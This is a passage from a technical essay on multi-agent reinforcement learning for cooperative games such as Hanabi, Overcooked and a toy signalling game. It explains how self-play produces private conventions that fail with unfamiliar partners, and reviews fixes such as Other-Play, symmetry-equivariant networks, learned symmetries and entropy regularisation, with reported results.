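| light on for cat, off for dog | takes "on" to mean dog | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| sets the light at random | takes "on" to mean cat | 1 | 0 | 0 on average |
| light on for cat, off for dog | always leaves | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| always removes the barrier | names the animal he sees | 0 | 0 | 5 |

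When Bob reads the code backwards, the team gets the worst possible result even though Alice signals and Bob listens perfectly. Both bonuses are as high as when he reads it correctly. When Alice always removes the barrier, her action never varies, so it carries no information and has no measured influence, yet Bob learns exactly what he needs to know.

A large enough bonus would even make Alice play worse. Suppose half the Bobs she meets use each code, all of them guess, and she earns an extra β points per bit of influence, with her influence computed separately for each Bob. Signalling is then worth β points to her on average and removing the barrier is worth 5, so she signals when β is above 5, although signalling earns the team nothing on average. If the program instead used a model of the average Bob, who says "cat" half the time whether the light is on or off, her influence would be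 zero and she would still remove the barrier. The bonus, like the value of the signal, therefore depends on which partner the designer puts into the formula.

### Paying for correct beliefs

A better test of understanding is whether the listener ends up believing the truth. In Cat and Dog, the reward could be the change in the probability Bob gives to the real animal. That reward is +0.5 if Bob reads the light correctly or Alice removes the barrier, and −0.5 if he takes the light to mean the other animal.

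*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this kind in a version of the game Among Us. One player, the imposter, secretly kills the others, the crewmates, who try to finish their tasks and vote the imposter out. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice in free text before the vote. The crewmates' only reward from the game is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which gives almost no information about whether any particular sentence helped.

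The training adds one signal for listening and one for speaking. Each crewmate learns to predict who the imposter is after every message, and when it speaks, it earns a reward that depends on how its message changes the other crewmates' beliefs about the imposter's identity. Between messages, the game software measures these beliefs by asking every crewmate how it would vote. Listening has to improve along with speaking, because a crewmate who cannot weigh evidence gives the speaker no useful feedback.

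With both signals, crewmates won twice as often as with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untuned models more than four times their size. They learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence. As language models, they also started with an advantage that Alice lacks, because a sentence like "I saw green next to the body" already meant something to all of them.

The method needs the correct answer during training, which is easy to supply in a simulated game. Its reward also still depends on the beliefs of particular listeners. If the crewmates came to use some odd phrase as a code for "green did it", the phrase would earn as high a speaking reward as plain evidence, but a newcomer wouldn't understand it. Sarkar and colleagues tested their crewmates against imposters that adapted to them, which shows that the strategy holds up against new opponents, but not whether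 it works with new teammates.

### When a bonus picks the convention

An added reward can also decide which convention a team learns, even if the designer later removes it. For example, Hu and colleagues wanted an unusual Hanabi partner to test their agents with. Agents trained with Other-Play, a form of self-play that relabels the game for one partner, mostly use ranks to point out playable cards. If the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and a partner has just drawn the red 3, they hint "3". Hinting "red" would be just as easy, but only one of the 12 runs in the original Other-Play work had learned a colour-based policy.

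To produce such a policy reliably, Hu's team gave the agent a bonus for every colour hint during the first half of training, then removed the bonus for the second half. The agent, named Color Bot, still relied on colours at the end. Once both copies treat a colour hint as meaning "play this card", a copy that switches to ranks on its own will lose points, so the ordinary score is enough to maintain the convention.

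Rank-hinting Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 points out of 25 with Color Bot and 22.81 with an agent from their own family that also used ranks. The bonus rewarded a type of move without referring to partners or meaning, but it still determined which type of hint would carry the message. It also led to other arbitrary conventions. Hu et al. got more consistent results when they removed the partner's last action from the agent's input.

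Designers can do the same thing on purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give one selected agent a second goal on top of the team's task:

$$U_{tot} = U_{task} + U_{sec}$$

An extra module gives guidance to that agent alone, and its teammates adapt through ordinary training. This is meant to choose among equilibria that are equally good for the task. The tests include Hanabi, where the second goal can be to follow a particular convention. In Cat and Dog, both codes earn 10, so a small extra reward to Alice for lighting the bulb for cats would be enough to make her prefer that code. Bob would learn the same code without an extra reward.

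In Hanabi, some conventions are better than others, so too large a reward for what an action conveys could lock a team into a poor one. Rewarding Alice this way helps only if Bob trained with her or learned the same convention elsewhere. Liu and colleagues solve the problem of getting a team to settle on one convention. If future partners already follow a convention, rewarding it in training makes sense, but the designer has to know which one it is.

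### Rating every move

A designer can have a language model rate a hint before anyone responds to it. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models on Hanabi and had them rate every legal move from −1 (terrible) to 1 (excellent) each time they chose a move. The resulting dataset, HanabiRewards, covers 560 games. An earlier workshop version, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, presents these ratings as data for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgements serve as another's reward.

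The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 6,000 samples rated by OpenAI's o3. The model proposed moves and received o3's ratings of them as rewards, so it could learn from a hint without waiting for the partner's reply. Its average score rose by 7.5 points (156%) when the prompt listed what each player could deduce about the cards, and by 6.6 points (138%) when the model had to track that itself. It finished about 3 points behind o4-mini, a much larger model. These averages come from five games at each player count from two to five, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

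However, the ratings are a model's estimates and can differ from the actual returns. In one game in the paper, o4-mini has the last turn and every card that could still score is in the discard pile, so all its moves lead to the same final score. Yet it rates discards 0.7 or 0.8 and rates hints −1. The paper calls its method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for consistency with earlier work, but concedes that the ratings are not strictly verifiable.

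o3's ratings pass on its assumptions about partners to the small model, along with its skill at the game, because rating a hint requires an assumption about how the partner will interpret it. The partners in the games o3 rated were other copies of o3, and it fixed each rating before they moved. If o3 predicts that a rank hint will make its partner play a card, it will rate the hint highly, and the small model will learn to give such hints whether or not its own partners would respond that way.

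For some hints, the partner's particular way of interpreting them hardly matters. At the start of one game, the small model, before any training, reasoned that hinting "1" was pointless because its partner already knew about the card, but the partner could not see it. A separate version of the model, trained to imitate the written answers of o3 and Grok-3-mini, rated the same hint 0.9, and its partner played a 1 on the next turn. Every 1 is playable when all the stacks are empty, so almost any competent partner can act on the hint's literal meaning. A hint that depends on which of two cards the partner will pick is riskier, and o3's rating would be right only for partners who pick as o3 expects.

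The trained model's scores come from teams of its own copies. The paper's only test of mixed teams put one Grok-3-mini among o4-mini players and did not include the small model. The mixed teams scored between all-o4-mini and all-Grok teams, which suggests that these two models understood each other reasonably well. One could find out whose interpretation the ratings favour by having several different partners finish the game after the same hint and comparing the results with o3's rating.

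## Self-play and the private conventions it produces

Most agents for cooperative games learn from the score alone, by playing with copies of themselves. For two players, self-play searches for the pair of policies that earns most together:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2), \qquad J(\pi^1, \pi^2) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

Self-play searches for a pair of policies that maximizes J(π¹, π²), the expected team score when the first player follows π¹ and the second follows π². This score doesn't measure how well π¹ does with any other partner. If a second training run finds another pair, (ρ¹, ρ²), with the same maximal score, the mixed team's score J(π¹, ρ²) can still be very low.

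### From coincidence to convention

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) analyses a very small model of how a code arises. The model amounts to Cat and Dog without the barrier or the option to leave, and both players win if Bob names the right animal. Alice has one urn for each animal, holding balls marked "on" and "off". Bob has one urn for each setting of the light, holding balls marked "cat" and "dog". Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. Each player draws a ball from the urn that matches what they see, acts on it, and puts it back. After a win, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn.

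1. At first every choice is a coin flip. Suppose the animal is a cat, Alice happens to draw "on" and Bob happens to draw "cat". They win, so Alice's cat urn now holds two "on" balls and one "off", and Bob's urn for "on" holds two "cat" balls and one "dog".
2. At the next cat, Alice turns the light on with probability 2/3, and Bob then says "cat" with probability 2/3. Their chance of winning on a cat has risen from 50% to about 61%.
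3. When a dog appears, "on" now wins only a third of the time, while "off" still wins half the time. "Off" therefore collects extra balls faster, and one lucky guess about a cat has begun to give dogs the other signal.

Argiento and colleagues proved that the players' coordination becomes optimal in the long run. The two codes are mirror images, so each is equally likely to emerge, and luck in the early draws strongly influences which one does. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) showed that in larger games the expected payoff still rises on average, but the players can end up with many different codes, including imperfect ones in which two states share a signal.

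Much the same can happen in Hanabi with a neural network in place of the urns. Suppose an untrained agent hints "red" slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. Playing the newest card then scores slightly more often after a red hint than after other hints, so training raises the value of that reply. The hint's training target includes the partner's reward, so the agent learns to hint "red" more often when the newest card is playable, which makes the partner's reply score even more often.

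Once agents have settled on a code, it is hard for them to switch to another. Bard and colleagues point out that a signal's value depends on which other situations the agents use it in, so trying out one action at a time gives a misleading estimate of how well a new code would work.

### Exploration blurs the message

Trial and error causes a second difficulty. A Q-learning agent usually explores by taking a random action with probability ε and its preferred, or greedy, action otherwise. Its partner then can't tell whether a move was a message or an accident. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of action u as

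$$\pi(u \mid \tau) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[u = u^*(\tau)] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|U|},$$

where u\*(τ) is the greedy action, |U| is the number of actions, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not. The last term is the same whatever the agent has seen, so it carries no information.

Exploration makes rare messages lose the most reliability. Suppose an agent's greedy policy gives a certain hint only when its partner holds a particular card, which happens 2% of the time. Without exploration, the partner can be certain it holds the card when it receives the hint. With 20 actions and an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, the highest Hu and Foerster used in Hanabi, the partner should be only 79% sure. At ε = 0.3, it should be only 49% sure.

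The Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, avoids this by exploring whole codes instead of single actions. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a third party who sees only what all the players can see. Before each move, this third party announces a complete instruction, such as "on for a cat, off for a dog". The player whose turn it is looks at the animal and does what the instruction requires. Everyone then updates a public belief, a set of probabilities for the hidden information that depends only on what all players know:

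$$B_{t+1}(f) \propto \mathbb{1}[\hat{\pi}(f) = u]\; B_t(f)$$

Here f is what the mover might have seen, π̂ is the instruction and u is the action. The update rules out every f for which the instruction would have produced a different action. To explore, the program draws another instruction, perhaps the reverse code. In reality the players do this without a third party. Each one works out the instruction from the public belief and a random seed they all received before the game, so Bob always knows which code Alice is trying.

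A two-player Hanabi game can start with about 6.2 × 10¹³ different pairs of hands, too many to track. BAD therefore keeps separate probabilities for each card and estimates how to update them from sampled hands, 3,000 at a time during training. It averaged 24.17 points, or 23.92 if games lost on lives score zero. About 40% of the information in its beliefs came from conventions. When one player hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next in over 80% of cases, whatever that card's color.

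The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) is much simpler. During training, each agent selects both an action to play, which may be random, and a greedy action, the one it currently estimates to be best. Its partner receives the greedy action as an extra input, so it can learn which action the agent would have played without exploring. Agents stop exploring after training, so the two actions are then identical and the partner can get the greedy action by observing the one played.

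Hu and Foerster first tested SAD on a two-move game in which a team can score 8 without communicating and 10 if the first player's action reveals a card. Independent Q-learning averaged about 9.5, and adding the greedy action as an input raised this to 9.97. In Hanabi, the same input raised the average score over 13 runs from 21.18 to 22.06 in five-player games, but only from 23.83 to 23.87 in two-player games, where there was little left to gain.

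Both methods make messages clearer by giving the listener information about the speaker's policy that an unfamiliar partner would not have. BAD's players share a policy and a random seed, and SAD's partners see each other's preferred actions throughout training.

### Strong teams that can't mix

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how well SAD agents play with partners they did not train with. They trained 12 agents, three runs of each of four network designs, and had every possible pair play 10,000 games of two-player Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

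Many of these pairs differed in network design as well as random seed, so the seeds are not the whole cause. The same paper reports that a SAD agent from the earlier work scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in seed. The researchers had picked that agent for its high cross-play score, so it is a favourable case. Adding a training task, in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable or could be discarded, raised the average score with other runs substantially, to 17.65. Hu and colleagues think this task encourages agents to rely on the literal content of hints.

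The favourable case did well with other seeds but was not a good partner for people. Twenty members of a board game club, who were familiar with Hanabi but not experts, each played a game with it. They averaged 9.15 points, including points scored in lost games, and lost all three lives in 85% of games.

Bard's team had found the same pattern a year earlier with its actor-critic agents. The ten best runs all scored 20 or more in self-play, but some scored almost nothing with any other agent. Separate runs of Rainbow, the Q-learning agent, instead learned similar strategies, mostly using rank hints to mean that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that this happened because Rainbow has no memory beyond the last action, which leaves fewer strategies open to it, and because its heavy early exploration gives every run nearly the same starting values. Rainbow was also a weaker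 player, with a best self-play score of 20.64.

### Tables of responses

A score of 2.52 shows that two agents misunderstand each other without showing how. To find out, researchers let an agent play with itself many times and count how often each action follows each other action:

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid a_t)$$

Each row of the resulting table gives the replies to one action, so if two agents' rows for the same hint differ, they probably read that hint differently. Hu and colleagues made such tables from 1,000 games per agent, and Bard and colleagues made them for several of their agents. They found mismatches like these:

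| Hint | One agent | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| the fifth colour (SAD agents) | discard the first card | play the second card |
| any colour (actor-critic agents) | discard the fourth card | play a card that depends on the colour |

In the first case, when an agent tries to get its partner to discard a useless card, the partner may play a different card instead and lose a life.

A mismatch between agents' conventions for a hint does little harm if they rarely give that hint. Hu and colleagues also trained two separate groups of agents whose tables for colour hints were very different. Agents from different groups still averaged about 20 points together, because they seldom gave colour hints.

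The tables also leave out conventions that depend on context, because each entry is an average over a whole game. David Wu, who wrote a strong hand-coded Hanabi program called FireFlower, found one such convention in BAD's games. When losing the partner's newest card would hurt the team's score, BAD protects it so reliably that the partner can infer from almost any other move that the card is safe to lose. The exception is when the partner already has an obviously useless card to discard. A table of replies to each hint would largely miss this convention, because it has no row for a hint that the agent chose not to give.

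Fukushima and Puphal measure the convention gap separately for each kind of situation. They also test how much a convention contributes to the score by forbidding the plays that depend on it. In agents trained with off-belief learning, forbidding several kinds of play together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from forbidding each kind alone added up to 0.77. When the researchers blocked one kind of play, the agents made some of the blocked plays in other situations, so removing a single convention can make it look less important than it is.

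### Why the same training works in chess and Go

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where the strange habits of a program that has only met itself do little harm. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and this makes optimal policies interchangeable. Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria from separate training runs. Then

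$$u(x, y) \le u(x, y') \le u(x', y').$$

The left inequality holds because y is the second player's best reply to x, so no other reply gives the first player a lower payoff. The right one holds because x′ is the first player's best reply to y′. Exchanging the two equilibria gives the same chain in the opposite direction, so all the payoffs are equal. Therefore x does as well against y′ as against the opponent it trained with. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, add that this applies when the opponent also plays optimally. Against a weak opponent, one optimal policy may win by more than another.

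In a cooperative game, y is the best reply to x because it maximizes the shared payoff. The left inequality therefore reverses to u(x, y′) ≤ u(x, y), which sets no lower limit on the mixed team's payoff. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that avoid collisions by swerving. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

*ConventionPlay* defines two conventions as incompatible if any mixed pair scores at least a fixed margin δ below the lower of the two policies' self-play scores. For the two light codes in Cat and Dog, δ can be as large as 20.

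Some cooperative tasks have no such gap. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested all pairings of driving agents from five self-play runs and found that agents from different runs did about as well together as copies of one agent. This may be because drivers can see most of what they need to know, so they gain less from a private code.

Good visibility does not always enable agents to work well with unfamiliar partners, though. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) used a multi-agent version of PPO to train teams in a cramped kitchen from the original Overcooked, where players see everything. The agents earned 18.49 with their own teammates and 2.99 with ten kinds of unfamiliar partner. Before this training, the same agents had earned about 12.8 with those partners, so learning to fit their teammates made them much worse with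 others. The paper attributes the drop to fixed routes through a tight space. Agents that have settled who goes where can block a partner who moves differently, even when neither is sending a message.

### When a private code does no harm

A team that will always play together loses nothing by using a code that outsiders can't read, and an arbitrary code can be extremely efficient. For example, HatBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, works out a recommended move for each teammate, gives each recommendation a number, adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed amount. It then gives the hint that stands for that remainder. Every teammate can recover their own recommendation from this one hint, because they can see the other players' hands and subtract those players' numbers. WTFWThat, another hand-written program with a similar encoding, averages 24.89 points with five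 players and gets a perfect score in 91.5% of games. The best five-player SAD agent averaged 23.01.

People can sometimes understand a private code. Wu found most of BAD's hints sensible and thought a person could explain them. Bard and colleagues think people could learn HatBot's scheme.

This defence of private codes holds only while the team stays closed to outsiders. If an engineer retrains only one member with a new seed, that member becomes an outsider, as does a human operator who takes over a seat. Play with outsiders can also fail abruptly. SmartBot, another hand-written program, assumes that its partners follow its own rules. When Bard and colleagues paired it with their actor-critic agents, it crashed because the agents made moves it treated as impossible, and simple fixes only raised the score to zero.

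The published scores give a rough estimate of how often agents must play with their own team for private conventions to raise their average score. Agents trained with off-belief learning (Hu and colleagues), which read actions literally, average 20.92 in self-play, and in theory separate runs of that method produce the same policy. Suppose they score 20.92 with every partner trained by the same method, while SAD agents score 23.97 with their own team and 2.52 with agents from other runs. The SAD agents then average higher only if they play more than about 86% of their games with their own team. If one game in five is with agents from another run, their average drops to 19.68.

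## Removing conventions that depend on arbitrary labels

In Cat and Dog, separate self-play runs can learn opposite light codes that differ only in which name goes with which animal. Training can remove this source of failure by making the names useless. An agent that can't count on its partner to give things the same names has to find a way to play without them. Hu and colleagues based a 2020 training method, Other-Play, on this idea.

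### Agreeing on a method but not on a code

Other-Play is meant for a task that Hu's team named zero-shot coordination. Several designers, for instance the makers of different self-driving cars, build agents that will have to work together. The designers may agree on a learning algorithm in advance, but they train their agents separately, and the agents get no practice games before the test. In a two-player game each designer trains a full team. The cross-play score of two teams π and ρ is the average over the two ways of mixing them:

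$$XP(\pi, \rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi^1, \rho^2) + J(\rho^1, \pi^2)\big]$$

An agent built for this task only has to work with agents whose designers used the same algorithm and also wanted an agent that works with unfamiliar partners.

Hu and colleagues add that the designers share no names for the game's states, actions and observations. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of all three that leaves the rules and rewards as they were:

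$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s, a),$$

and likewise for the probabilities of the observations. Exchanging cat and dog throughout Cat and Dog is a symmetry, and so is exchanging "on" and "off". In Hanabi the five colours can trade places in 120 ways, all of them symmetries. The ranks can't trade places, because every stack has to run from 1 to 5.

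A symmetry also turns one policy into another, by the rule

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(h)) = \pi(a \mid h).$$

If π uses "on" for cat, swapping the animals gives a policy that uses "on" for dog. Without shared names, a designer can't tell which of the two policies a stranger will have learned.

### Training with a relabelled copy

Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises the average score when a random symmetry relabels the partner's policy:

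$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here φ is drawn uniformly at random from the game's symmetries. In Cat and Dog, a light code matches the relabelled partner's code half the time, so it scores 0 on average. Removing the barrier scores 5 under every relabelling, so agents trained with Other-Play remove it.

The objective looks lopsided, since only one player gets new labels, but it equals the score of a team in which both players do. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, because the game itself is symmetric. One can therefore apply a second random symmetry φ₁ to both sides:

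$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi_2} J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2} J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1\phi_2(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2} J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))$$

The last step holds because, for any fixed φ₁, φ₁φ₂ equals each symmetry exactly once as φ₂ ranges over all the symmetries. On the right-hand side, each player independently picks a random relabelling of its policy before the game and keeps to it. Hu and colleagues call this strategy the uniform mixture. Other-Play therefore finds the policy whose uniform mixture scores highest, and that policy's training score predicts its score with any new partner that has learned a relabelled version of the same policy.

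The method needs little new code. At the start of each training game, the program gives every agent its own random relabelling and translates what the agent sees and does. In Hanabi, the cards that Alice sees as red may look blue to Bob. If she tries to use "red" to mean "play your newest card", Bob receives a hint about some other colour four times in five, so the rule seldom works and training doesn't reinforce it. The numbers on the cards aren't relabelled, so a hint about 3s reaches him unchanged.

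### The lever game

Hu's team illustrate the method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they earn the amount written on it, and otherwise nothing. Nine levers are marked 1 and the tenth is marked 0.9.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 point and earns the full point in training. Another run probably settles on a different lever, so agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. With Other-Play, this mismatch also occurs during training, because relabelling moves the partner's choice to a random one of the nine. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has that value, so a team that pulls it earns 0.9 every time. In 30 runs of each method, the Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs, while the self-play agents earned 1 in training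 but failed to coordinate across runs.

Training against a large group of self-play agents would not teach an agent to choose the 0.9 lever. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to such a group is to pick at random among the other nine levers, because none of its members ever pulls the 0.9 lever. That lever is a good choice only if the partner was also trained to work with strangers.

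### Hanabi with other programs and with people

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) and used the 120 colour permutations as the symmetries. They also tried adding the card-prediction task. Each row of the table covers 12 agents with the same mix of network designs as before.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
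|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points with almost no drop in self-play scores. Card prediction, which has nothing to do with symmetry, raised cross-play scores by slightly more, so arbitrary colour codes can't fully explain the failures. Combining the two methods worked best.

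Other-Play agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but cross-play scores fell as the networks grew more complicated. One of the weaker agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours can't disrupt this code, because it doesn't depend on which colour is hinted.

The same 20 board game players who averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent also each played one game with the best agent trained with both additions. They averaged 15.75 points with it and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% with the self-play agent. (Both averages include points scored in lost games.) The players knew nothing about either agent and played with them in varying order. Each shuffled deck was used once with each agent, with a different player each time. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks,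 tied on two and lost on three, which would be very unlikely if the two agents were equally good partners (p = 0.004). But the test compared only one agent of each kind, and the self-play agent came from earlier work with a different training set-up, so Other-Play may not account for the whole difference.

Other-Play has helped less in Overcooked V2. Gessler's team ran each method ten times in the six main kitchens, and Chirra and colleagues reprint the results. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score in all six kitchens, but in four of them the average was still between −11 and 4, while self-play agents scored 145 to 194 there with their own partners. In the other two, it reached 47 and 62. In every kitchen, Other-Play agents also scored lower with their own partners than self-play agents did.

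### Repeat or switch

Hu and colleagues gave an informal proof that Other-Play is the best algorithm the designers could agree on, and that none of them would gain by using a different one. The proof assumes that only one policy, apart from relabelled versions of it, has the highest Other-Play score. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail by constructing a game in which two policies that are not relabelled versions of each other both have the highest score.

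It has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and before the second round each sees which lever the other pulled. Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so both players choose at random and average 0 in the first round. If their choices differed, they can do no better than choose at random again. If they happened to match, they have two good ways to continue:

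- both *repeat* the lever they pulled
- both *switch* to the other lever

If both players repeat or both switch after a match, they earn 1 in the second round. Matches occur half the time, so a team that follows either rule averages 0.5 in total. If one player repeats and the other switches, they lose 1 after every match and average −0.5.

Relabelling can't separate the two rules. A symmetry relabels the whole game consistently, so a player who repeats under one set of labels also repeats under any other. Both rules have the highest possible Other-Play score, and both emerged about equally often in experiments by Treutlein's team. Randomly paired agents from a group with this mix score 0 on average, no better than two players who pull levers at random throughout.

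Treutlein's version of Other-Play also swaps the players at random. Otherwise, a team could agree that player 1 always repeats its first choice and player 2 always copies it, which would guarantee a match in the second round. But another team could reverse the roles, and a pair with one player from each team could then have two copiers.

SAD agents with Other-Play scored 23.93 when playing with themselves and 15.32 when playing with each other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from the same flaw rather than imperfect training. They didn't test this in Hanabi, but the "any colour means fifth card" agent shows that such a code can persist there.

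### Breaking the tie

Treutlein's team began repairing the proof by defining the problem precisely. In their label-free coordination game, each designer receives a copy of the same game with the labels independently shuffled, and trains a team on it. A program translates the resulting policies back to the original labels, takes one agent from each designer and has them play together. The best training algorithm is the one with the highest expected score when every designer uses it.

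Their solution is to have every designer use the same rule for choosing among the policies with the highest Other-Play score. The rule must not depend on names and must always pick a single policy. For example, it could pick the policy whose two rounds are most alike, which is "repeat". Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play with such a tie-breaking rule is optimal, and that no designer gains by departing from it. The proof, in outline, is that shuffling the names makes every policy behave like the uniform mixture of its relabelled versions, so no algorithm can earn more than the highest Other-Play score, and designers earn exactly that score when they all choose the same highest-scoring policy.

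For the experiments they used an arbitrary rule that works in any game:

1. Train several teams with Other-Play, using different seeds.
2. Record games by each team, and replace every name with a number that shows when it first appeared.
3. Feed these records to a neural network with fixed random weights, which gives each record a meaningless number.
4. Keep the team with the highest average number.

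When each designer chose among 32 teams in this way, agents from different designers scored close to the theoretical maximum.

Treutlein and colleagues proved their method optimal but concluded that something was wrong with the problem. The designers succeed because they all use the same random network, which is as arbitrary a convention as agreeing on what the light means. The formal version of zero-shot coordination rewards the kind of agreement that zero-shot coordination is meant to exclude.

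A more natural tie-breaking rule, such as a preference for simple policies, would avoid this in the two-lever game. It would not help in another game they devised, where one player has an extra task in a third round. The extra task distinguishes the players, so the best Other-Play policies use it to determine which player switches levers after a mismatch and which stays put. The team then always matches in the second round. But nothing in the game suggests which player should switch, so it is sensible for strangers to both choose at random. That scores half a point less on average, so Other-Play never learns it and no tie-breaking rule can select it.

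Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers may share general ideas for an algorithm but not code, parameters or seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague and leave a formal definition to others.

### Building symmetry into the network

Other-Play shows a network many relabelled games and relies on it to learn that the labels don't matter. The network may learn this imperfectly. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, enforce it instead. A policy is equivariant if relabelling what it sees relabels what it does in the same way and changes nothing else. Any network ψ can be made equivariant by averaging:

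$$S(\psi)(h) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\,\psi(g\,h)$$

The program applies every relabelling in a set G to the history h, runs the network on each version, translates the outputs back to the original labels and averages them. If h is first changed by a relabelling in G, the average contains the same terms in a different order, so only the labels of the result change. This requires G to be a group, so that combining any two of its relabellings gives another one in G. For Hanabi, Muglich's team used a group of five colour permutations, which rotate the colours in a cycle, and a group of ten, which can also reverse the cycle. Using all 120 colour permutations would have taken more computation.

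The averaging can be applied to a finished agent without any more training. With the group of ten it had these effects on cross-play:

| Agents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

Averaging does not change a network that is already equivariant, so the improvement in the Other-Play agents shows that their training had not made them fully equivariant. The gain for SAD was small because averaging the responses of an agent that treats each colour in a completely different way produces nearly random play, which is equivariant but useless. "Repeat" and "switch" are both equivariant too, so requiring equivariance does not determine which of them a network will use.

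### Symmetries learned from play

Other-Play and symmetric networks both need a person to list the game's symmetries, and they treat two policies as equivalent only if a symmetry of the game's rules maps one to the other. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) relaxes both requirements. It defines a symmetry as a relabelling of actions and observations that turns every policy with the best self-play score into another policy with that score, even if the relabelling doesn't preserve the rules. In a small example, two players can coordinate on either of two actions, which lead to different states but earn the same total reward. Swapping the actions changes which states follow, so it isn't an ordinary symmetry, but it is an expected return symmetry.

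Every ordinary symmetry is also an expected return symmetry, so using expected return symmetries in Other-Play trains an agent with a wider range of good partners. The definition covers only policies that give every action a nonzero probability, with better actions more likely. Otherwise, a relabelling could scramble an agent's behaviour in situations that good teams never reach, and the score would not change.

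In Hanabi, each designer discovers the symmetries from its own agents:

1. Train six teams by self-play and freeze them.
2. Pick two actions at random and exchange them.
3. Train a second network to alter the observations so that the frozen teams, with those two actions exchanged, score as highly as possible.
4. Do this for 64 pairs of actions and keep the 11 relabellings that preserve the score best.
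5. Train a new team using Other-Play with these 11.

Muglich and colleagues compared three groups of five agents, all trained with a multi-agent form of PPO.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| PPO and Other-Play with 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| PPO and Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned symmetries worked far better than the true ones, which again suggests that most failures in Hanabi come from conventions that don't depend on the names of colours. The result in Overcooked V2 is much less encouraging. In the one kitchen tested, average cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so the agents became more consistent mainly by getting worse at the task.

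The method also solves a three-lever version of Treutlein's game. Strangers can always match in the second round because the first round leaves one lever distinguishable from the other two. This is the lever both players pulled if they matched, or the one neither pulled if they didn't. The learned symmetries still fail with two levers, since no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

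### Rewarding unpredictable play

A much simpler change has produced the best agreement between runs in Hanabi. Policy-gradient methods usually include a small entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, show that a large enough bonus leads separate runs to the same policy. The weights move in the direction

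$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t))\Big],$$

where the entropy coefficient α sets the size of the bonus.

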